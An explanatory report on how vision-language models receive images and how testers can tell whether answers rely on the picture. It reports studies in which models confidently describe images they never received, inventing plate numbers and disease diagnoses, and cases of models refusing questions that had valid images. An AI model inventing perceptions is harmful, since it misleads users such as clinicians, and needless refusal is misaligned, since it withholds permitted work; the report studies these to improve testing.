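# Testing whether multimodal AI systems really perceive images

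## How an image reaches a model, and how a model can answer without using it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, for example, can attach a photograph, a chart or a scanned page and ask a question about it. Developers usually test such a model's vision with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions about images with known answers, and report the share it gets right.

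That share is hard to interpret. Most dogs have four legs, so a person can usually say how many legs the dog in a picture has without seeing the picture. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a high score can therefore mix answers the model got from the image with answers it got from the question text. Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models trained on an early set of questions about photographs could often answer from the question alone. To separate seeing from guessing, a tester first needs to know what reaches the model.

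### From the file to the visual tokens

Suppose a user sends a 200-by-200-pixel photograph of a dog with the question "How many legs does this dog have?" The provider's software decodes the file into a grid of coloured pixels. Claude receives none of the file's metadata, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, and OpenAI's models process neither metadata nor the original file name.

Anthropic's software then checks the image's size. Claude models from version 4.7 on accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, the units of image input. Other Claude models accept up to 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. The software shrinks any image that exceeds either limit, keeping its proportions, then pads every image with empty space on the right and bottom edges, up to the next multiple of 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned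 at 1075×1520 pixels. Both sides are within the lower edge limit, but the page would need 2,145 tokens, so for models with the lower limits the software reduces it to 924×1307 pixels and pads it to 924×1316. Small print loses about a seventh of its height, and the user sees no sign of the change. Developers can set an option that makes the request fail instead of shrinking the image.

Claude reads the padded picture in patches. A patch is a small square block of pixels, here 28×28, and each patch becomes one visual token, the numerical representation of part of an image that the language model receives alongside the words. The number of tokens is

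⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For the dog, 200 / 28 is a little over 7, so the picture needs 8 patches each way and costs 64 tokens. The last column of patches holds a strip of photograph 4 pixels wide and 24 pixels of padding. By the same formula a one-pixel image still costs one token. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, which matters for anyone who draws small test pictures.

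OpenAI's current models use 32-pixel patches and do not enlarge small images, so the dog takes 7 × 7 = 49 patches. OpenAI bills this as 59 tokens because it multiplies the patch count by 1.2. For large images, a setting called "detail" controls how much the software shrinks them. With GPT-6 Astra, a 2048×2048 scan keeps all its 4,096 patches at "original" detail, but is reduced to 1600×1600 pixels (2,500 patches) at "high" and 512×512 pixels (256 patches) at "low". The default behaves like "original" for GPT-6 Astra and like "high" for GPT-5.4, so the same file may reach the two models at different resolutions. Several older models, including GPT-4o, count 512-pixel tiles instead of patches.

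For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, the number of tokens per image depends on a setting the developer chooses, not on the image's width and height. Google's *Media resolution* page lists about 1,120 tokens by default, 280 at the low setting and 2,240 at the highest.

A raw patch is a block of colour values, 2,352 of them for a 28×28 square with three colours per pixel. In most models, a vision encoder, a neural network already trained on a large number of pictures, turns the patches into something a language model can use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the full process for an open model from Alibaba. An encoder called SigLIP-2 computes a set of features for each patch. A small network called the merger then compresses the features of each 2×2 group of patches into one visual token of the size the language model takes as input. The patches are 16 pixels wide, so each token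 covers a square of 32×32 pixels, and an 896×896 image comes to 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts from images. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, so that fine visual detail reaches the language model by a second route.

Some models don't use a pretrained encoder. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and a few recent models have no encoder and pass lightly processed patches directly to the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, compared these designs by training them on the same data with the same total computation. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. Models with no encoder did worse on questions about images, especially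 those that required reading text and charts, although their scores on pure language tasks were comparable. A model's design therefore partly determines which details it can pick up, regardless of whether it uses them.

In the last step, the language model receives the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer a piece at a time. In Brown and colleagues' models, every word can draw on the other words as well as all the visual tokens that come before it. Neither this design nor the training requires the model to rely more on the picture than on the words. These models learn by predicting text and are not scored on the visual tokens, so when the earlier words already give away the next one, the picture adds little to learn from. When Brown and colleagues trained on text alone for the first quarter or more of the run, while keeping the number of images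 the same, the finished models did clearly worse on visual questions.

### Rival explanations of a correct answer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a dog on a lawn and asks how many legs the dog has, and the model answers "four". We can't tell from the answer alone how the model reached it. The model may have found the legs and counted them, or it may have recognized a dog on a lawn without making out the legs. It may have ignored the picture and relied on the word "dog" in the question, or copied the number from a caption. The upload may also have failed, so that the model received no picture.

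Compression experiments show how well a model can answer from only the gist of a scene. *Glance, then Select* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, kept only one visual token in twenty, spread over the scene without regard to the question. Its score fell from 60.0 to 45.3 on GQA, a set of general questions about photographs, and from 89.9 to 77.4 on POPE, which tests whether a named object is present. The drop was much larger on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, where its score fell from 94.6 to 32.1. Shrinking the pictures has a similar effect. *Visual Tokens on Demand* (2026) reports the largest losses on charts, body poses and recognising the same person in different photographs, while scores on coarser tasks held up.

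A good score on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model resolves detail. But the figures somewhat overstate how well a model can answer from gist alone. The encoder processed the full picture before 95% of the tokens were removed, so each token that was kept could carry information from its surroundings. Some of the remaining score must also come from questions that need no picture.

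A model can answer without using the image by relying on its language prior, which is the answer its training makes likely given the text alone. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, give the example of a photograph with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but a model may fill the blank with "volleyball" because it is the usual beach game.

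Fang and colleagues also asked the models yes-or-no questions about such pictures. In the cases where Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had answered with the wrong word suggested by the text, it answered yes 92.9% of the time when asked whether the right thing (here, soccer) was in the image. This suggests that a model can register a detail and still answer from its prior. I would not rely on the exact figure, because a habit of agreeing would produce much the same pattern. The correct answer to that question was always yes, and when asked about the misleading alternative, the model correctly answered no in only 16.1% of these cases.

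How often a model can answer correctly from its priors alone depends on the questions. Singla and colleagues took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and asked six open models the original questions. The models got 40–69% right with the image and only 5–9% without it. Guessing from the question rarely works on that set but often works on others, so a benchmark score means little until someone has measured how well the model scores without the images.

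The answer can also come from other text, such as a caption, a retrieved document or an earlier turn of the conversation. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) took questions that 11 models had answered correctly and added a misleading argument that contradicted the picture. Performance dropped by an average of 48.2% after a single round.

A model that repeats a false caption may not be following the caption, because it may favour that answer anyway. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) separates these cases by running each conflict in both directions. If the first trial pairs a picture of A with a text that names B, the second pairs a picture of B with a text that names A. A model that follows the text answers B and then A, a model that follows the picture answers A and then B, and a model that favours one answer gives it both times. LLaVA-1.6, an older open model, followed the text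 in 40.9% of the pairs and gave the same answer twice in 40.6%. A test in only one direction could have counted both as following the text.

The explanations can also mix within one answer. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, asked four open models questions such as "What color is the sky?", with a passage describing a gray sky and a photograph of a blue one. They then blurred the photograph or scrambled the passage by degrees. A simple sum predicted the models' preferences:

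score = a·T + b·V + P

A positive score favours the passage's answer and a negative score favours the photograph's. T is the strength of the evidence in the passage, V is the strength of the evidence in the photograph, and P is the model's leaning before it sees either. The weights a and b are how much the model counts each source. In a made-up example where both weights are 1, T is 4, V is −5 and P is −1, the score is −2 and the model answers "blue". If blurring the photograph changes V to −2, the score rises to 1 and the model answers "gray", even though the photograph still affects the score.

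Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on cases where they had degraded at most one source, then tested the weighted sum on new cases where they had degraded both. The sum accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth. A rival rule, in which the model follows only the stronger source, accounted for 45–61%. These were small models choosing between two fixed answers, but the result is a good reason to ask how much the picture contributed, not only whether it did.

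*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an image upload fails, a model may still confidently describe an image, without indicating that the image is missing. Such a description is called a mirage. A wrong answer in a test may therefore result from a broken upload, in which case it isn't evidence of how well the model perceives images.

### What counts as a grounded answer

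In the rest of this report, an answer is "grounded" if changing only the relevant part of the image changes the answer accordingly. For example, if someone edits a photo of a dog on a lawn to add a fifth leg to the dog and changes nothing else, a grounded answer to "How many legs does the dog have?" changes from "four" to "five".

The definition is based on a change because a single answer cannot show whether the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about answers given with the image present, so the experimenters compare them with the answers the model gives without one. But matching answers do not prove that the model ignored the image. If a model says that a dog in a photograph has four legs, and gives the same answer without the photograph, it did not need the photograph but may still have counted the legs in it. Only a photograph of a dog with some other number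 of legs can show whether the model counts them or answers without looking.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.5-9B answers "stroller" to the question "What is the woman pushing?" After the stroller is edited out of the photograph, the model switches to "none". It could give that answer because the experimenters had included "none" among the options. If they had offered only four objects, the model would have had to name one of them, and the result would have been much harder to interpret.

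Models can fail such a test by a wide margin. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) examines LVR, a method in which the model generates internal visual states before it answers. Edits to the images changed the correct answer in 81–86% of the pairs, but the model changed its prediction in only 6–13%.

The condition "nothing else" is the hardest to meet. Erasing an object leaves a smudge, and a model may react to the smudge. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which uses a similarly narrow definition of grounding, controls for this by comparing regions. It replaces the visual tokens in the region that should hold the evidence with an average of their neighbours, and measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls. It then does the same to regions of equal size elsewhere in the picture. Only a larger fall for the evidence region counts as grounding. For whole pictures, the equivalent is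 a control image that matches the test image except for the feature under test.

The part of an image that is relevant to a question is hard to isolate. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) split 93 scenes into layers, one for the background and one for each object, which together reproduce the original exactly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.6% of the questions correctly from the whole picture and 34.0% from the same layers shown separately. Models could do worse with only the layers that held the answer than with the complete scene. So the surroundings help a model interpret the evidence, and a test that cuts the evidence out of its scene also removes that help. It is safer to alter one feature and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

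For some questions, the relevant part of the image is the whole scene. A model can tell a beach from an office by the gist of a photograph, and that answer is grounded. A grounded answer can still be wrong. If a model always counts one leg too many, it is wrong about every dog, but its answers still depend on the picture. The term applies to individual answers rather than to whole models, because the same model may read a street sign from the image and guess the colour of the car beside it.

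This definition concerns how a system uses information. A machine that sorts parcels by camera meets it if a different label sends a parcel down a different chute, and we can check that without knowing whether the machine has experiences. Likewise, a grounded answer from a vision-language model is not evidence for or against conscious sight.

### Five probes and what they predict

A tester can apply the definition with five simple probes. The tester can leave the image out (a no-image test), send a single pixel or a blank page, or attach a false label to a real picture. The tester can also use a counterfactual image, which shows a familiar thing altered so that the usual answer is false, or a bistable image, such as the duck-rabbit, which has two incompatible readings.

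Each column of the table shows the results to expect if a single explanation fully accounted for a model's answers. If a model combines several sources of information, its results will fall between the columns. A model that never received the image behaves like one that ignored it, so the two share a column. Abstention means declining to answer because the image is missing, blank or insufficient. Chance level is the score that random answering would get.

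| Probe | Model uses the relevant detail | Model uses only the gist | Model follows its language prior, or no image arrived | Model follows other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Abstention, or a fall towards chance level unless the question gives the answer away | The same | Same answer as with the image | Same answer while the text remains |
| Single pixel or blank page | Reports a blank, or abstains | The same | Describes the scene that the question implies | Describes what the text names |
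| Real picture with a false label | Answer matches the picture | Rejects a label that clashes with the whole scene, may accept one that is wrong about a detail | Usual answer to the question | Answer matches the label |
| Counterfactual image (a five-legged dog) | "Five" | "Four" | "Four" | Whatever number the text gives |
| Bistable image, then a version redrawn to allow one reading | Gives both readings, then only the one that remains | Gives the well-known readings for both versions | Gives whatever the question suggests for both versions | Gives the reading that the text names |

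## Asking the question with no image attached

The simplest of the five probes is to ask the question without the image. A tester can then measure how often the model answers correctly anyway, and how often it describes an image that nobody sent. These results are easy to confuse because the same run produces both, but they indicate different faults. Correct answers usually mean that the questions are too easy to guess, while confident descriptions of missing images are a fault in the model.

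### The three runs

The tester asks each question three times, in a new conversation each time so that nothing carries over.

1. **No image, no hint.** The tester sends the question exactly as written and does not mention that the image is missing. "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" works well, because it presupposes a picture.
2. **Guess mode.** The tester sends the same question, still without the image, and adds that the image has been removed and that the model should take its best guess.
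3. **Normal run.** The tester sends the question with its image.

| No image, no hint | Guess mode | With image | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the image is missing | Wrong | Correct | The image probably supplied the answer |
| Reports that the image is missing | Correct | Correct | The question can be guessed, but the model notices the gap |
| Confident and correct | Correct | Correct | The question can be guessed, and the model might not notice a failed upload |
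| Confident and wrong | Wrong | Correct | The image probably supplied the answer, but the model might not notice a failed upload |

These readings apply to sets of questions. On a single question, a lucky guess can produce any of the rows.

The instructions need checking before the first run. Many benchmark prompts tell the model to base its answer on the image or to select exactly one option, and both instructions push it to answer when it should say that the image is missing. One remedy is to add an answer option for this case. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark on visible flaws in AI-generated pictures, offered the choice "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 picked it every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 picked it 32.1% of the time.

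The tester also has to sort the replies carefully into plain answers, guesses with a warning that the image is missing, refusals that cite the missing image, and empty replies. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 4,751 questions with and without images, under a tight limit on output length. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of the questions without images, but also to 38.4% of those with images. Counting empty replies as refusals would therefore have greatly overstated the model's caution.

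### How often models describe a missing picture

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford drew wide attention to this probe in March 2026 with the study *Mirage*. They built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates and star charts. They sent the questions as plain text with no system prompt. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

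All the leading models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a standard evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Such disagreements suggest that anyone who suspects a mirage could check by asking the same question several times in new conversations. Invented details are likely to vary more across the answers than details read from a real picture, which should stay much the same.

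Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. The model named a disease more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, combined. Heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas were among the most common diagnoses. If an image fails to upload in a clinic's software, the model could therefore report an urgent condition without any basis. The frequencies may differ when a user simply forgets to attach an image, because the prompt here falsely stated that one was attached.

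Falsely telling a model that an image is attached strongly affects how often it produces mirages. The researchers noticed fewer mirages in the companies' chat products than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but the rates were similar when they added the line "Number of attachments: 1" in the chat products. So a rate measured in one setting doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

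The scoring method also affects the rates. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. Every other reply counted as a mirage, even a two-word answer with no visual description. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 replies. The smaller model caught 96% of the mirages that people had identified, but people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. The sample included replies about wrong images, which this model judges poorly, so the overcount on Phantom-0 may be smaller.

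### How much of a benchmark score survives

In 2017, Goyal and colleagues found that models were guessing answers from the wording of questions, and they built a balanced set of questions that made this harder. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues made the common answers in testing different from those in training, and models that relied on the wording did badly. By 2024, developers of new benchmarks were using the no-image run to filter questions. MMStar, for example, leaves out questions that models can answer without the picture.

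*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) shows why a filter is needed even when experts write the questions. Twelve biologists wrote questions about microscope images, spending 30–40 minutes on each question. A language model then turned them into multiple-choice questions in the usual way, and GPT-4o answered 93% of these correctly without the images. Many of the wrong options were vague or could be ruled out with general knowledge of biology. The team built a program to rewrite the questions until such shortcuts disappeared. The best model then scored 53% with the images.

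Asadi and colleagues tested four newer models on MicroVQA and five other benchmarks. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 43.8%, and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71. But a model that picked options at random would also get some questions right, and it would get them right in both runs. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives a fairer figure:

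share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

If every question has five options, chance is 20% and the share is 23.8 / 41.5 = 0.57. But the guessing rates that Ahmed and colleagues calculate for a sample of 500 imply an average chance level of about 22%, so some MicroVQA questions seem to have fewer options. With chance at 22%, the share falls to 0.55.

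Asadi and colleagues report enough counts to repeat the calculation for nine model-benchmark pairs. MedXpertQA-MM consists of medical exam questions, and MMMU-Pro of university-level questions in 30 subjects.

| Benchmark and chance level | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, 22% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
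| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

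The correction lowers the average from 0.63 to 0.46. That is still high for tests meant to measure vision, but well below the headline figure of 70–80%.

Two of these nine pairs also contradict Asadi and colleagues' published claim that, in every pair they tested, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy that the images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. The counts in the table may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.

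Chance matters even more for yes-or-no questions, which make up the study's version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.67.

The ratio is also misleading when scores are very low. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles on which people average 96.1%. With reasoning set to minimal in both cases, GPT-5.5 solved two puzzles without the images and two with them. Its mirage score would be 1, even though it could solve almost none of the puzzles from the text alone. Testers should therefore report both accuracies and the chance level along with any ratio.

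A model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when there is one. The scores therefore don't support the claim in The Decoder's article *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* that the images contributed only the remaining 20–30% of the models' performance.

### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark makers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, it did better without being told in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

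The result is surprising because the model has the same information both times. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues, while a model that proceeds as if it had an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. As evidence, they found that Gemini 3 Pro, given no images, scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about these particular question sets.

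There are more ordinary possible explanations. The guess-mode sentence also asked the model to write down its reason, which the ordinary prompt did not. It was added to a prompt that still told the model to answer from the image, so the instructions conflicted. The comparison also covers only one model. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism, and *Mirage Probes* has since looked for a mechanism in models' internal activations. Whatever the cause, a filter based only on guess mode will miss some of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

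### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could do with text alone by training one that cannot take images. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the X-rays removed. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

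On test questions held back from training, this model beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of its written explanations were indistinguishable from the genuine ones.

The human evidence in this comparison is limited. *ReXVQA* (2025) had three radiology residents, doctors still in training, answer questions on 200 cases, and the best of them scored 77.27%. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind with their answers, so it could learn which options tend to be correct on this benchmark without learning to read X-rays.

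The result is strong evidence that the exam can't establish whether a model reads X-rays, since a model can top it without seeing one. The weakness also appears without special training. Ahmed and colleagues tested five general models on a sample of ReXVQA, where chance is about 25%, and the models averaged 61% without the images and 74% with them.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

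Asadi and colleagues propose a fix called B-Clean. First, all the models being compared answer the whole benchmark without images. The evaluator then removes every question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro.

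Luck alone would delete many of these questions. If n models each guess at random and each has a probability p of being right, at least one of them is right with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three models guess at random on a question with five options, the probability that at least one answers correctly is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. With MicroVQA's chance level of about 22%, it is 0.53, so the evaluator would discard about half of the benchmark because of guessing alone. B-Clean deleted 77%, which is clearly more, but that figure is a poor estimate of how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

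The problem grows with the number of models. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the rule to their five models, it flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions. With five random guessers, it would have flagged 69.9%. The models' figure was lower partly because they sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. The rule flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, and these are much more likely to be real leaks because a random guess almost never succeeds. A better filter for multiple choice would test each question many times with the options shuffled, and delete it only if a model beats chance.

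Scores fell sharply on the 240 questions that remained in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1 dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 63.5% to 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 68.8% to 23.2%. GPT-5.1 got about 37 questions right, while random guessing would have got about 53, so the new scores can't be taken as the models' true visual ability.

The way B-Clean selects questions can explain a score below chance. Suppose a model that ignores images takes a test of 100 five-option questions. It answers 40 correctly from general knowledge and guesses on the other 60, getting 12 right. B-Clean removes the 52 questions the model answered correctly. If the model guesses again at random on the remaining 48, it will get about 20% right. If it repeats its earlier guesses, it will get none right, because B-Clean kept only the questions the model had guessed wrong. After cleaning, the score of a model that ignores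 images can therefore fall anywhere between zero and chance. GPT-5.1's score is consistent with a model that often gave the same wrong answer with the image as without it.

Filtering the questions also lowers the scores of models that do use the image. Questions that are easy to guess tend to be easy in general, so deleting them leaves a harder test. Questions with a wrong answer key are also more likely to survive, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong in both runs. Part of the drop on MicroVQA therefore comes from the filter, but the published scores don't show how much.

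On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that no model had answered without images, by contrast, the three models scored between 67.1% and 72.8% when given the images. Chance is 25%, so they could hardly have done that without using the images.

Asadi and colleagues also report that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places both times. After cleaning, the two models were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM, or about five and ten questions. Differences that small could easily be chance. GPT-5.1's loss of its 8-point lead on the full MMMU-Pro is more notable. The researchers recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

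### Faults in the benchmark and faults in the model

High accuracy without images points to a flaw in the benchmark and undermines any claim that the score proves vision. It is not a fault in the model if the prompt required it to pick an option, just as students answer exam questions they are unsure of. The text-only radiology model is a clear example because it cannot process images at all.

Describing an image it never received counts against a model, even if its answer happens to be right. The model could have pointed out that the image was missing, and a user has no way to tell the invented description from a real one. The failure also counts against the software around the model, which could check that an image has arrived before passing on the question.

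Neither result shows that a model ignores images it does receive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, comes close to reading the study that way in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He quotes the study's abstract and concludes "AGI this stuff ain't". He adds that many jobs that require visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe until someone develops entirely new techniques, and that nobody can trust a humanoid robot that does not understand the visual world.

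Asadi and colleagues make the more careful claim that current benchmarks often can't distinguish visual understanding from good inference based on text. They write that they "do not claim that models never use images", or that all high scores are invalid.

The evidence favours the narrower claim. The cleaned MMMU-Pro scores support it, and on some other benchmarks nearly all of the score depends on the image. The five models that Ahmed and colleagues tested averaged 12% on questions about scanned documents without the scans and 89% with them. On questions about text in photographs, their average rose from 9% to 84%. On the medical exam questions in MedXpertQA-MM, the images added only about one point. Marcus's doubts are reasonable for tasks like this last one, where good scores are little evidence of sight, but they do not extend to vision as a whole.

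### Results on newer models

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, ran the test on 28 models with 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra, gels and microscope images. They had already removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 points on average. The last column of the table shows how often a model declined to answer, citing the missing image.

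| Model | With images | Without images | Cited the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

Across all 28 models, only 9.2% of the replies cited the missing image. The other 90.8% were not necessarily all mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format and a guess with a warning counted as an ordinary answer. The judge in the Stanford study would have accepted the warning, so the two studies' rates can't be compared directly.

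The table also shows how refusals distort the mirage score. Gemini 4 Argon's score is 31.4 / 54.9 = 0.57 and GPT-6 Astra's is 0.37, but much of this difference comes from Astra's refusals, not from less reliance on the text. Astra declined nearly half of the questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. Of the questions it did not decline, it got 38% right, compared with 32% for Gemini. This doesn't show that Astra is better at guessing, because it may have declined the hardest questions. The score means little for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 500 of the questions even with the images attached.

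The same model can also behave differently on different types of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) contains questions about several views of one scene. Without images, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, refused all 300 questions about whether the views were consistent and 293 of 300 about spatial layout, but only 21 of 700 that asked it to count objects. Three other open models never refused. A tester who had tried only spatial questions would have concluded that Gemma reliably detects a missing image.

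### Why models invent pictures, and whether training can stop it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it, and show that the difference in training loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image. H measures how uncertain the answer is given what follows the bar, and I is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known.

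Suppose that 98% of the dogs in the training photographs have four legs and 2% have three, and that the photograph always shows how many. A model that ignores the photographs then loses only 0.14 bits on average per question about the number of legs. If the questions were about collar colour, with four equally common colours, it would lose 2 bits, about 14 times as much. Training therefore pushes the model much more strongly to use the photograph for collar colour than for the number of legs.

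Another part of the explanation is that ordinary training examples always come with the right picture, so training doesn't teach a model what to do without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely picture for the question. Since people tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, this could explain why invented scans so often show disease.

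Their experiments support the second part. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary examples alone, then tested it on blank and mismatched images. The share of replies that treated such an image as valid evidence rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. When they added blank and mismatched images to the training, with a refusal as the correct reply, the share fell to 6.1%. It fell only to 77.3% when they instead taught the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images.

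OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It removed important content, such as the image that a question referred to, from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. On questions about charts with the charts removed, OpenAI classed 9% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. Yet GPT-5 was among the models that described missing images more than 60% of the time on Phantom-0, so good behaviour on missing charts evidently does not guarantee good behaviour on missing X-rays. The two tests used different questions, prompts and scoring rules, and Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT models with reasoning turned off.

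This kind of training can also make a model refuse too often. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, training on blank and mismatched images raised the refusal rate on questions with valid images from 1.6% to 22.2%. A tester who sees few mirages should therefore also check the normal run for refusals.

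## Sending a single pixel, a flat colour, a blank page or noise

A tester can also send an image file that contains almost nothing. Unlike a missing image, such a file has a correct description, which the tester already knows. If the file is a white rectangle and the model describes a kitchen, the model made the kitchen up. The method also works in software that requires an attachment with every question.

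### Making the images

Each image takes a line or two of code. In Python's Pillow library, for example, `Image.new("RGB", (400, 400), "red")` makes a red square.

| Image | How to make it | What to ask | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 1×1 pixels in one colour | "Describe this image." | Whether the model invents a scene |
| Coloured square | 400×400 pixels in a randomly drawn colour | "What colour is this image?" | Whether the image arrives and the model reads its colour |
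| Blank page | All white, black or grey, the same size as the picture it replaces | The question that belongs to the original picture | Whether the model answers without evidence |
| Noise | A random value for every pixel | The question that belongs to the original picture | The same, with an image that is not uniform |

*To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) creates its noise images by scattering pixel values around mid-grey, with a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255.

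Replies to noise are the hardest to interpret, because people also see things in it. According to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), people led to expect faces or letters report them in about a third of pure-noise images. The paper also finds that some image encoders impose their own pattern on noise. So a model that mentions a faint face may be making the kind of mistake people make, but a description of a street with three parked cars is made up.

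### One pixel

Anthropic's developer guide happens to contain a one-pixel test. Its sample code includes two 1×1-pixel PNG images, encoded as text, one pure red and the other pure blue. The code sends the red one with the request "Describe this image." and later sends both with the question "How are these images different?"

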